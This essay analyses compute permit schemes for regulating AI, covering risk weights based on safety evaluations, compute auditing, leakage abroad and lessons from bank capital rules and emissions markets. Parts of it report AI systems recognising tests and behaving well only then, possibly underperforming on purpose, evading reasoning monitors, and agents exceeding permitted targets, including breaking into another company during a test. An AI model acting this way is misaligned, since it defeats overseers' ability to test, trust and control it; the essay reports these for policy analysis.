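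The main target is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. According to the essay, a successful jailbreak often takes 50 to 500 attempts, which together cost a few dollars now and would cost hundreds or thousands under the scheme. Suppose the first attempt costs 1 cent and each later one costs 2 per cent more than the last. 500 attempts would cost about $10,000 instead of $5, but 50 attempts would cost only 85 cents. The charge would therefore stop an amateur who needs hundreds of attempts but have almost no effect on someone who succeeds within the first 50.

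A more ambitious version would set the price by tracing the model's internal activity as it answers, which might catch requests that only look harmless. mhdempsey concedes that tracing a short prompt still takes a person a few hours.

Christoph's scheme and Risk Tokens both multiply a basic charge by an estimate of risk. An evaluator's error in Christoph's scheme would misprice everything a developer trains that year, while a classifier's error in Risk Tokens would misprice only one conversation. Risk Tokens would also record which customers keep probing for dangerous information, and this record may be more useful than the price.

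The price seems a poor defence against catastrophe, because a group seriously planning a biological attack can probably find $10,000. Refusing to answer would work better. The price might also force legitimate researchers on small budgets to stop, so the essay suggests allowances and grants for them. If the AI company keeps the money, it earns more from a dangerous question than from a harmless one, a problem that a tax would avoid.

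### What evaluators could and couldn't conclude in 2026

A developer's weight would depend on how well its safeguards hold against outsiders and on how its models behave when nobody is attacking them. Safeguards are easier to test, because a tester can attack them and count the failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

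Even here, it isn't obvious how to turn a score into a weight. On a single attempt, Astra fails about a fifth as often as Sol. But if every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times gets past Astra 59 per cent of the time and past Sol 99.5 per cent of the time. On that measure, Astra is about three fifths as risky as Sol. The regulator would have to guess how persistent attackers are before it could choose between the two weights.

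Tests of a model's behaviour can mislead if the model recognises that it is being evaluated and changes how it behaves, which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls *evaluation awareness*. Such a model may behave well in every test and badly in use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell such simulations from real use. Any evaluator whose results set a developer's permit bill would need to check this too.

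Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, has twice said that its tests showed little about a model's alignment. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the model often said that it was in a test, and Apollo believed it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. Transformer reports that, after testing OpenAI's Astra, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, says that Astra could tell it was in a test around half the time, and that OpenAI released it even though the testers couldn't say whether it was safe.

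In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI reports that Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48 per cent of the time, and that Astra never did. On its face, that result would earn Astra the lowest weight available when calculating OpenAI's permit bill.

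Evaluation awareness may not explain all of the improvement. Suppose Astra were as prone as Sol to overstep but always behaved when it recognised a test. If it recognised half of the tests, it would still have overstepped about 24 per cent of the time. Its score of zero therefore suggests that it either is better behaved or recognised nearly every instance of this test. The second is possible, since Rodriguez's figure is for tests in general rather than this one. In a 9 September change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI noted that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

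Reading a model's written reasoning used to offer a second check. OpenAI now says that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read this reasoning, although its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

Tests of ability have similar weaknesses. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published an outside review of the risk report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The reviewer agreed with the report's main conclusions, but "substantially on priors", meaning largely because of what he already believed. He thought the experimental evidence that the model couldn't evade monitoring was fairly weak, partly because the model may have recognised the tests and partly because the testers may not have elicited its full abilities. An assessor can therefore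 believe a model is safe without being able to show it, and a regulator could hardly justify a discount worth $210 million on that belief alone.

### When banks calculated their own risk weights

Christoph points to banking, where regulators already use risk weights. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. The international Basel standards set the minimum at 8 per cent of each loan's value multiplied by its risk weight. A loan of €100 million needs €8 million of capital at a weight of 100 per cent and €4 million at 50 per cent. A bank whose loans have lower weights can therefore lend more on the same capital, just as a developer with a lower weight could train more on the same permits.

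The first Basel rules, in 1988, gave each broad category of loan a fixed weight. From 2007 the second version let banks calculate weights with their own models, if a supervisor approved the models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the results in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data chose to use models. These were the largest banks and made about half the loans.

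Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years, and only after a bank had used a model internally for at least three. During that period, a bank's own estimates determined the capital it needed for some loans but had no effect on the capital it needed for others. Many firms also borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan of each kind. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default within a year, so differences between firms couldn't explain a systematic gap between the two banks' estimates.

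Banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected how much capital the bank had to hold, which reduced the capital required by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Yet the loans in the new system performed slightly worse. Between 2008 and 2012 their average estimated default rate was 1.8 per cent, while the actual rate ranged from 2.1 to 3.0 per cent a year. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76 per cent more than they had to hold.

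The banks appear to have known that these loans were riskier than their estimates implied, because they charged average interest of 8.8 per cent on them, compared with 7.9 per cent on loans still under the old rules. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates of risk for the same firm in the same year. But Behn and colleagues don't accuse anyone of fraud, and they found no significant change in the estimates for existing loans once those loans moved to the new system. The error was greater in loans made after the reform, and part of it could be innocent, since a bank whose model underestimates a borrower's risk is likely to offer that borrower the best terms and win the business.

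The banks that used models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. Only big banks could afford the models, so a reform meant to make banking safer also helped those banks grow. Large AI developers would have a similar advantage if evaluations cost about the same for a small training programme as for a huge one.

Christoph's scheme differs in an important way: independent evaluators would do the testing. The German data slightly support independent testing, since the underestimates were smaller for firms that also had an outside credit rating, but these firms were only 0.1 per cent of the sample. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could have solved the problem by writing the models themselves, because supervisors had already approved every model and banks would change their behaviour to suit any model that set their capital.

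AI regulators would also have a much harder time detecting mistakes. The German data covered about 66,000 lending relationships in 2008, of which more than a thousand ended in default within a year, so researchers could compare the estimates with what happened. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, so a weight could be far too low for years before a catastrophe revealed the error.

### Making a rough weight safer

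Christoph replies to such worries that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". The German study partly supports him. The models used to set capital requirements were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. They ranked borrowers fairly well, but their risk estimates were too low overall. If AI evaluations have the same fault, a regulator could use them to rank developers while holding the industry's average weight fixed, so that when one developer's weight falls, the others' rise. Careful developers would still pay less than careless ones, but a general improvement in test scores wouldn't let the industry use more compute.

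Giving every developer the same weight is also a guess, and it removes the reward for better safeguards. A regulator that knows how often its test is wrong can adjust the cap to compensate. In the earlier example, if one risky developer in five passes by mistake, the average risk from such developers rises from 12 to 14.1, and cutting the cap to 10.2 permits brings it back to 12. But nobody knows the error rate of a test that the model may detect.

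A floor under the weight doesn't require that knowledge. The latest Basel rules include a stricter minimum for the default estimates that banks put into their models and a limit on how far the models can reduce a bank's total requirement. With 12 permits and a developer whose true weight is either 0.8 or 1.5, a floor would work like this:

| Lowest weight allowed | Compute the developer can use | Risk if the true weight is 0.8 | Risk if the true weight is 1.5 |
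|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 12 | 22.5 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 9.6 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 1.5 (no discount) | 8 | 6.4 | 12 |

A floor of 1.2 caps the worst case at 1.25 times the intended risk. But it also limits developers whose safeguards really work to 10 units of compute when 15 would have been safe enough.

Outside assessors would help reduce bias, particularly if developers neither chose nor paid them. Christoph proposes spending some of the revenue from permit auctions on evaluation, which could cover the assessors' fees. But independent assessors are still limited by weak tests. Apollo, for example, is independent but couldn't tell whether Astra was safe.

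The remedy that best fits the evidence is to start every developer at the high weight, which can rise but can't fall until the developer proves that it deserves a lower one. Failing a test usually reveals more than passing one, because a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Under this rule, Sol's 48 per cent would raise OpenAI's weight at once, while Astra's zero wouldn't lower it until evaluators had shown that the result holds in real use. Astra's better resistance to jailbreaks might earn a small reduction sooner.

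This would give developers a reason to test as little as possible, so the regulator would have to make the tests compulsory and treat a missing result as a failure. With the tests available now, most developers would probably stay at 1.5, and the scheme would work like a plain cap of 8 units of compute, except that a developer who found a convincing way to test its models could gain up to 7 more units.

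## Metering, auditing and enforcing compute limits

Even a simple cap on compute works only if, before a company hands in its permits, the regulator knows which chips the company controls and how many hours they ran. If the permits cover only some kinds of work, such as training or research, the regulator also has to know what the chips were used for.

### Chips, hours and purpose

Chips are the easiest to trace. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists. A regulator could therefore follow large shipments from the factory to the data centre, though smugglers would try to evade this tracking. Rented data centres are harder to regulate, because the owner and the user may each assume that the other will hand in the permits. The rules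 could require the user to hand in permits and the owner to report the rental, which would give the regulator two records to compare. Under a similar scheme in the UN brief, a developer would notify an authority before a large training run, and the cloud company would check the notice before providing the chips.

Hours of chip use are harder to verify, but engineers could help by fitting data centres with tamper-detecting meters that record how much power each chip draws and how much data passes between chips. An inspector would then notice if a chip the company listed as idle was drawing full power. But these meters can't show what the chip is computing.

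The purpose of a computation is the hardest thing to establish. A chip training a filter to block questions about bioweapons may draw the same power, and run much the same code, as one training a more capable model. The purpose may also be mixed, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more closely could make it both safer and more useful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, predicts that most research will be mixed in this way, and adds that a regulator would know far less about the work than the company does.

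Bornstein and Bedi's permits for deployment and Christoph's permits for training both require someone to distinguish training from deployment. A cap on all compute avoids this, but it restricts serving customers as much as training new models.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD) as a way to do the sorting. Lifland splits the auditor's job into checking that the compute the auditor can see matches the company's account of it, and checking that the company has no other compute. Larsen and Dean set out the procedure in detail.

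The company starts by logging every job in a database, with the chip type, the time and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the log also records the person responsible, the code, the data and links to any further jobs or AI agents that the job started, because a job that looks harmless alone may be part of something larger. For a customer's request, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the exchange. It also includes the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep it, in which case an auditor has less evidence to examine.

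Next, the company uses a ratio for each type of chip to convert all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. A ratio that undercounts a newer chip would hide compute, as would using the lower of the H100's two ratings. No single ratio will be right for every job, since a chip can be much better at answering customers' queries than at training models. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish their ratios so that outsiders could at least challenge them.

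AI tools and human staff then classify each job. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. This covers training, experiments on algorithms, preparing data, and the company's own use of AI to help with any of these. They admit they can't define the category precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use the remaining research compute for large advances in capabilities. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle because it is under repair, kept as a spare or not yet switched on.

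In one example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 per cent on customers. Misuse screening and other research take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle. The remaining 2 per cent serves customers but also feeds back into training, so it counts towards capabilities, bringing that share to 66 per cent.

The company would publish a breakdown like this perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute reported as outside capabilities research was in fact used for it, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96 per cent of the time. If only a hundredth was, the chance would be 26 per cent. Readers would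 also have to recognise these projects from their descriptions. If they recognised only half of them, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 96 per cent to 79 per cent.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. AI Futures Project's August proposals would give auditors the kind of access a trusted employee has, much more than a financial auditor usually needs.

The August proposals also suggest a way to avoid judging what a safety project is for. A company would have to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research and publish the code and results, and auditors would check mainly that it had published them. If the company used that compute to advance capabilities, it would pay for the work alone, but its competitors would benefit too. However, companies wouldn't want to use their best secret methods in experiments they had to publish, so they might learn less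 about their real systems from the safety research. AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities.

### Proof in place of trust

Cryptography could replace part of the auditor's judgment for some entries in the log. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The proof doesn't reveal the model's parameters. Suppose a company answers a customer with a much smaller model, logs the reply as coming from its largest one, and uses the compute it saved for research. The company couldn't produce a valid proof for that entry.

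In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, producing the proof took about 72 times as much chip time as serving the model normally. Proving every reply is therefore not feasible, but proving one in 1,000, chosen at random after the company has logged them, would add only about 7 per cent to the chip time. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

However, FlashProve covers replies, not training, and it can't show that a company has no other chips. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) says that tools for checking workloads aren't ready to use, though the author claims no expertise and relied heavily on AI for the research. In this view, a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and sending inspectors.

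Building checks into the chips is further off. Experts consulted for the UN brief disagreed about whether rival governments could ever rely on such checks. The optimists thought reliable enough checks would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production, while the pessimists thought they were impossible. A regulator overseeing domestic companies has an easier task because it can send people into their buildings and question their staff.

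### What a 6 per cent error could hide

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method would withstand determined cheating, and they expect a slowdown to give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities research, because both can happen without anyone setting out to lie. An employee with a target to meet may give every doubtful job the more convenient label. They estimate that, with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure, but they say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the plan.

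The disclosures express every category as a share of the company's total compute, so a 6 per cent error most naturally means that up to 6 per cent of the total could be missing or in the wrong category. If a regulator limited capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's compute, a company that reported 15 per cent could actually be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the rule allows. If the error were instead 6 per cent of the research compute alone, the true figure would be only about 16 per cent.

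On the first reading, the error weakens the strictest caps most. A cap of 30 per cent could allow up to a fifth more research than intended, while a cap of 5 per cent could allow more than twice as much as intended, because the true figure could be 11 per cent.

For a company with a million H100s, a 6 per cent error could hide the use of 60,000 chips. Running at 40 per cent of Nvidia's rating of 990 teraFLOP per second, those chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about seven weeks, enough for a whole training run of the size that now draws extra scrutiny.

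In a permit market, the reductions that companies trade may also be smaller than the metering error. In the example of ten identical companies, each used 10 units before the cap and then received 8 permits. If each can hide 6 per cent of its use, it can run about 8.5 units on 8 permits, and a quarter of the planned reduction disappears. If the regulator had asked for a cut of only 5 per cent, the companies could hide enough use to avoid reducing it at all.

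When permits can be traded, under-reporting by one company can let another use more compute. A company with 10 permits that uses 10 units but reports 9.4 has 0.6 of a permit to sell. The buyer then uses 0.6 of a unit more, so total compute rises although both companies appear to comply. A regulator that can measure compute only to within 6 per cent cannot tell whether a company selling a few per cent of its permits has reduced its use.

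A regulator could count the possible error against the company. If it wanted no more than 15 per cent of compute to go to capabilities research, and reports could be wrong by 6 percentage points, it would set the reported limit at 9 per cent. An honest company would then lose two fifths of its permitted research, which is a large loss to impose because others might cheat. The regulator could reduce the deduction for companies that gave auditors better access, which would give them a reason to cooperate. It could also count any unclassifiable compute as capabilities research.

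How much error to accept is partly a political choice. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Inspections also created opportunities for espionage, and AI companies would have similar fears about an auditor who could read every experiment in the log.

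An AI agreement could end in the same kind of compromise, with a limit on large training runs but none on the research behind them. Lifland warns that this would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while they waited for the regulator to approve a training run. Their company would then use all the improvements at once, and capabilities could jump suddenly. Rivals might also steal the improvements before the run was approved.

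### How a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms weaken a cap on compute even if auditors can measure compute perfectly, because they get more out of each FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training compute every nine months would. At that rate, 100 units of compute would achieve as much after a year as 252 units did at the start. To cancel this out, a regulator would have to cut the cap by about 60 per cent every year.

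The nine-month figure is fairly old, so the table shows how many times more a fixed amount of compute achieves at different rates of progress.

| Algorithms double the value of compute every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 | 64 |

A cap on compute might itself slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute helps to produce better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. If so, a company that can't add chips will also find fewer algorithmic improvements. But the model rules out the case a regulator would fear most, a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips.

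More recent evidence suggests that nine months may be too slow for the leading companies. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on progress at Anthropic in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration it saw, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The underlying data are private. The finding doesn't refute Whitfill and colleagues, since a company can speed up while its stock of chips keeps growing at the old rate. But it's a reason not to count on a compute cap to hold algorithmic progress to its historical pace.

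The scheme's design determines who benefits from the drift. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which raises what each developer can achieve. The access effect would weaken a scheme that exempts runs below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. After three years at the nine-month rate, an exempt run could match one that would have needed 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the start. The performance effect would help companies that hold permits, because they could build much more capable systems without buying more permits.

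A regulator could instead track capabilities and tighten the cap as they rise. AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had proposed pacing progress by the perplexity of models after pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. But it would miss gains from later stages, and developers might deliberately make their models underperform on any test that determined their limits.

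### Splitting runs and moving the work

An exemption for small runs gives developers a reason to split large ones. If permits apply only above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a developer can train a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, stop, and later train the same model with another 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Neither run needs permits, although the model has used 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total.

The remedy is to add up all the compute that went into the model, but there's no agreed way to do this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates of training compute include only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model. The EU's AI Act counts all the activities meant to make a model more capable before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. SB 1047, a Californian bill that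 the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Even a cumulative count misses some of the compute behind a model when one company trains it on the answers of another company's model, because the compute used for the first model doesn't appear in the second company's log. If every chip-hour needed a permit, nobody would gain from splitting a run, but university labs and small firms would have to buy permits too.

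Developers can also move work from training to *inference*, the running of a finished model. A model often does better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, so a company short of training permits can train a smaller model and use more compute to run it. A cap that covered both training and the company's internal inference would remove much of the incentive to switch between them.

Inference for customers still leaves a loophole in compute limits. An outside firm could use a company's model to generate data and send the data back for training. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers write. This would close the loophole, but companies would lose a useful source of information about how their models fail.

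### Leakage to other countries

A company under a national cap can rent chips abroad, which the UN brief warns could defeat checks that rely on a chip's location. A government can partly address this by requiring its companies to hand in permits for all the compute they use, wherever it is. It can't require this of foreign companies, so American debate about leakage is mostly about China.

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined how a slowdown by American AI developers would affect Chinese ones. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They follow it mainly through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one, but they also benefit from published ideas, stolen secrets, and training data that becomes cheaper a few months after American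 companies first buy it.

The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP estimates that the leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation. On these figures, each doubling of the compute ratio is worth about 3.25 months, so American companies could give up a lot of compute without losing their whole lead.

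The ratio is uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. The table applies the same arithmetic to both figures, and then to a US limit that cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of compute, as in one of Larsen and Dean's examples. It assumes that Chinese companies change nothing and that following always recovers half the lead.

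| US advantage in research compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead after following |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 to 1 | 10.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 16 to 1, after the US cut | 7.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 9 to 1, after the US cut | 4.7 months | 2.4 months |

The American lead shrinks but does not disappear, and ChinaTalk concludes the same about limits on compute. A lead of 2.4 months would leave little room for error, however, and could disappear if China obtained more chips or its developers pooled their existing chips. But ChinaTalk suspects that the American lead is about two months longer than comparisons of public releases suggest, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

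A cap on AI may leak less than a cap on steel. Foreign steelmakers gain a customer when Birch closes its plant, but foreign AI developers have less to copy when an American developer slows down. AI Futures Project makes this argument for acting without waiting for China.

How much a US slowdown would slow China depends on how much copying continues. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind, but a US slowdown will do less to slow it.

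### Penalties

A fine below the permit price puts a ceiling on that price, as it did when Birch could pay $15 instead of buying a permit for $20. Imperfect auditing lowers the ceiling further. If auditors find only one hidden unit in four, a $60 fine costs a cheat an average of $15 per unit, so Birch will still prefer to cheat. The fine must exceed $80 to make a $20 permit cheaper. A regulator that doesn't know its detection rate should assume a low one. It should also set the fine as a multiple of the permit price, so that cheating doesn't become attractive when a shortage of permits raises the price.

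Existing penalties are much too small to deter developers from hiding chips. Larsen and Dean would start by putting the disclosures into the safety frameworks that large developers must publish under SB 53, a 2025 California law. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, but 60,000 hidden chips would provide computing worth about $40 million in two weeks, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. They want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as a company's financial reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully for fear of signing something false.

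Harsh penalties make whistleblowers more useful. Many employees would probably have to know about a secret project on 60,000 chips, and any of them could report it. AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff, backed by legal protection and severe penalties, might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute, though it would prefer auditors. Whistleblowing and interviews work less well against misclassification, since the people who choose the labels may believe they are correct.

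Fines are a poor deterrent if a company thinks that one training run could put it permanently ahead of everyone else. It might accept any fine it could afford, and a larger one would only bankrupt it after the run was over. For such large runs, the regulator needs the power to block access to chips before training starts, as it could if cloud companies had to check for permission first.

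## What emissions caps achieved and why some failed

Christoph's case for compute permits relies on Europe's carbon market. He says the EU issued too many permits and prices crashed, but regulators then tightened the cap, and covered emissions have since fallen by roughly 47 per cent. The figure is right for 2023. It comes from a provisional European Commission estimate, reported by S&P Global (2024), that compares 2023 emissions with those in 2005, when the market opened. But comparing two years can't show how much of the fall the market caused.

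About ten of the 47 points of the fall date from 2023 alone, since the Commission's previous report had put the fall at 37.3 per cent, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Wind and solar drive record emissions cut under EU ETS*. Agence Europe's *European Commission’s 2023 carbon market report shows 16.5% reduction in emissions* attributes that year's drop largely to more wind and solar power and to a switch back from coal to gas. The permit price probably helped, because a power station needs more permits to burn coal than gas, but so did cheaper gas and subsidies for renewables.

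Emissions also fall when the economy is weak. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, says that emissions from German factories in the scheme fell by 5.5 per cent in 2025 largely for this reason. Even so, the Commission credits the market with the whole decline in the emissions it covers. Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026) quotes the Commission's statement that the system "has halved emissions in the sectors it covers".

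### How much of the fall trading caused

To find the market's effect, researchers have to estimate what the same factories would have emitted without it. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) did this for French manufacturers in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, using the fact that the entry rule applies to each plant rather than to the whole firm. A plant that burns fuel must join the market if its equipment is rated at 20 megawatts or more. A firm with a 25-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant therefore has one plant in the market, while a firm with two 15-megawatt plants has none, although both firms have 30 megawatts in total.

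Colmer and colleagues paired each regulated firm with the most similar unregulated firm in the same industry, based on measures such as emissions, staff, capital and imports in 2000, then compared the changes in their emissions. If a regulated firm went from 100 units to 80 while its match went from 100 to 95, this method attributes 15 units of the cut to the market and assumes the other 5 would have happened anyway.

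On average, the market cut regulated firms' emissions by 14 per cent in 2005–07 and 16 per cent in 2008–12. The firms appear to have invested in cleaner equipment. They didn't shrink or cut jobs, and they didn't import more carbon-heavy parts or buy electricity to replace the fuel they had burned, so the pollution doesn't seem to have moved elsewhere. By this estimate, the market accounts for 28 to 47 per cent of the fall in industrial emissions over those years.

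Even after matching, a typical regulated firm emitted about 2.6 times as much as the firm it was paired with, though the two groups' emissions had moved closely together before trading began. Colmer and colleagues estimated the effect at 8 to 12 per cent in an earlier draft, so the result depends somewhat on method. Similar studies they cite found cuts in Norway but none in Germany, and in Lithuania only emissions per unit of output fell. The French data leave out power stations, where the biggest recent reductions occurred.

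Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, pooled 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and permit markets. On average, introducing a carbon price cut emissions to 10.4 per cent below what they would otherwise have been. Journals tend to publish striking results, however, and the average reduction drops to 6.8 per cent among estimates with enough statistical power to be reliable. Nearly half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving them out barely changed the average.

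For the EU market, the estimate is a 7.3 per cent reduction in emissions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.0 to 10.5. Emissions in 2023 were 53 per cent of their 2005 level. If the market had the same effect that year, they would have been about 57 per cent without it, so trading would explain about 4 points of the 47-point fall. At the 16 per cent that Colmer and colleagues found, it would explain about 10. Both figures could be too low, since permits cost about $20 on average in the years the pooled studies cover and several times as much by 2023. But trading could explain the whole fall only if emissions would otherwise have stayed at their 2005 level for 18 years.

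Green (2021) was more sceptical. Her review of 37 studies, *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?*, found reductions of 0 to 2 per cent a year in general and 0 to 1.5 per cent a year in the EU. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues complain that she had no transparent method for combining the results. But the two reviews' results may be closer than they seem, because an extra cut of 1 per cent a year adds up to 7.3 per cent in less than eight years.

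It's hard to predict which schemes will do well. China's pilot markets cut emissions by 13.1 per cent with permits at less than $8, while British Columbia's carbon tax cut them by 5.4 per cent at $18. Cuts may have been cheaper to make in China. The largest estimate, 21 per cent, is for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a market for power stations in the north-eastern United States, where the price averaged $3. It is also the least believable, because cheap shale gas arrived at about the same time and the cap hardly limited anyone's emissions. Within a single scheme, the evidence still suggests that a higher price brings deeper cuts.

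### What trading added to the American caps

The most admired permit market is an American one for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. It began in 1995 with 263 of the dirtiest coal-fired generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units and capped emissions at half their 1980 level. *Lessons Learned from Three Decades of Experience with Cap-and-Trade* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2015) reports that emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, although coal-fired electricity generation rose by 25 per cent.

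This total also compares emissions before and after the cap, and cheaper rail freight contributed to the fall by making low-sulphur coal from the western states affordable further east. But sulphur emissions per unit of coal power fell by about half. Power stations monitored their emissions continuously, companies that exceeded their permits faced a fine of $2,000 a ton, and nearly all power stations complied.

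The cap limited the pollution, and trading made the limit cheaper to meet. Estimates of the saving run from 15 to 90 per cent, depending on which conventional rules researchers use for comparison. More than half of the saving came from banking, which let companies cut emissions early, when doing so was cheap. By 2010, however, court rulings and new regulations had virtually eliminated the market.

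The RECLAIM permit market in Los Angeles allows a more direct comparison with conventional regulation. In the early 1990s it replaced conventional rules at about 350 power stations and factories. Schmalensee and Stavins cite evidence that emissions at these sites were about 20 per cent lower than at sites under comparable conventional rules. So a permit market can replace rules about how each plant operates, and can reduce emissions more than they do. It still needs a direct limit on total emissions, which the cap provides.

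### Too many permits

The EU market opened in January 2005 with permits at about €8 a tonne, and by early 2006 they cost more than €30. Then the first verified emissions data showed that governments had issued about 4 per cent more permits than companies needed. The price halved within a week in April 2006 and fell to zero in 2007.

As with the ten identical companies, permits are worth little once everyone has enough, so even a small surplus can sharply lower the price. The EU made the fall in price worse by not letting companies carry permits from the 2005–07 period into the next one, which left spare permits with no future value.

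Bad data and bad incentives both contributed to the surplus. Few governments had measured factories' emissions before the market began. Each country also proposed its own cap, subject to the Commission's review, and had an incentive to be generous to its own industry. Governments would have the same incentive under an international compute cap if each counted its own companies' chips.

A high permit price can create a surplus by leading companies to cut emissions, so the surplus doesn't prove that the first cap achieved nothing. Suppose companies had 100 permits and emitted 96 units, after cutting emissions by the 7.3 per cent in the pooled estimate. Without the market they would have emitted nearly 104, more than their permits covered. French manufacturers did cut emissions during this period. Companies had a reason to invest in cuts, because futures contracts for permits in the next period,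 from 2008, were still trading at €15 to €20, and a new furnace bought in 2006 would save permits for many years.

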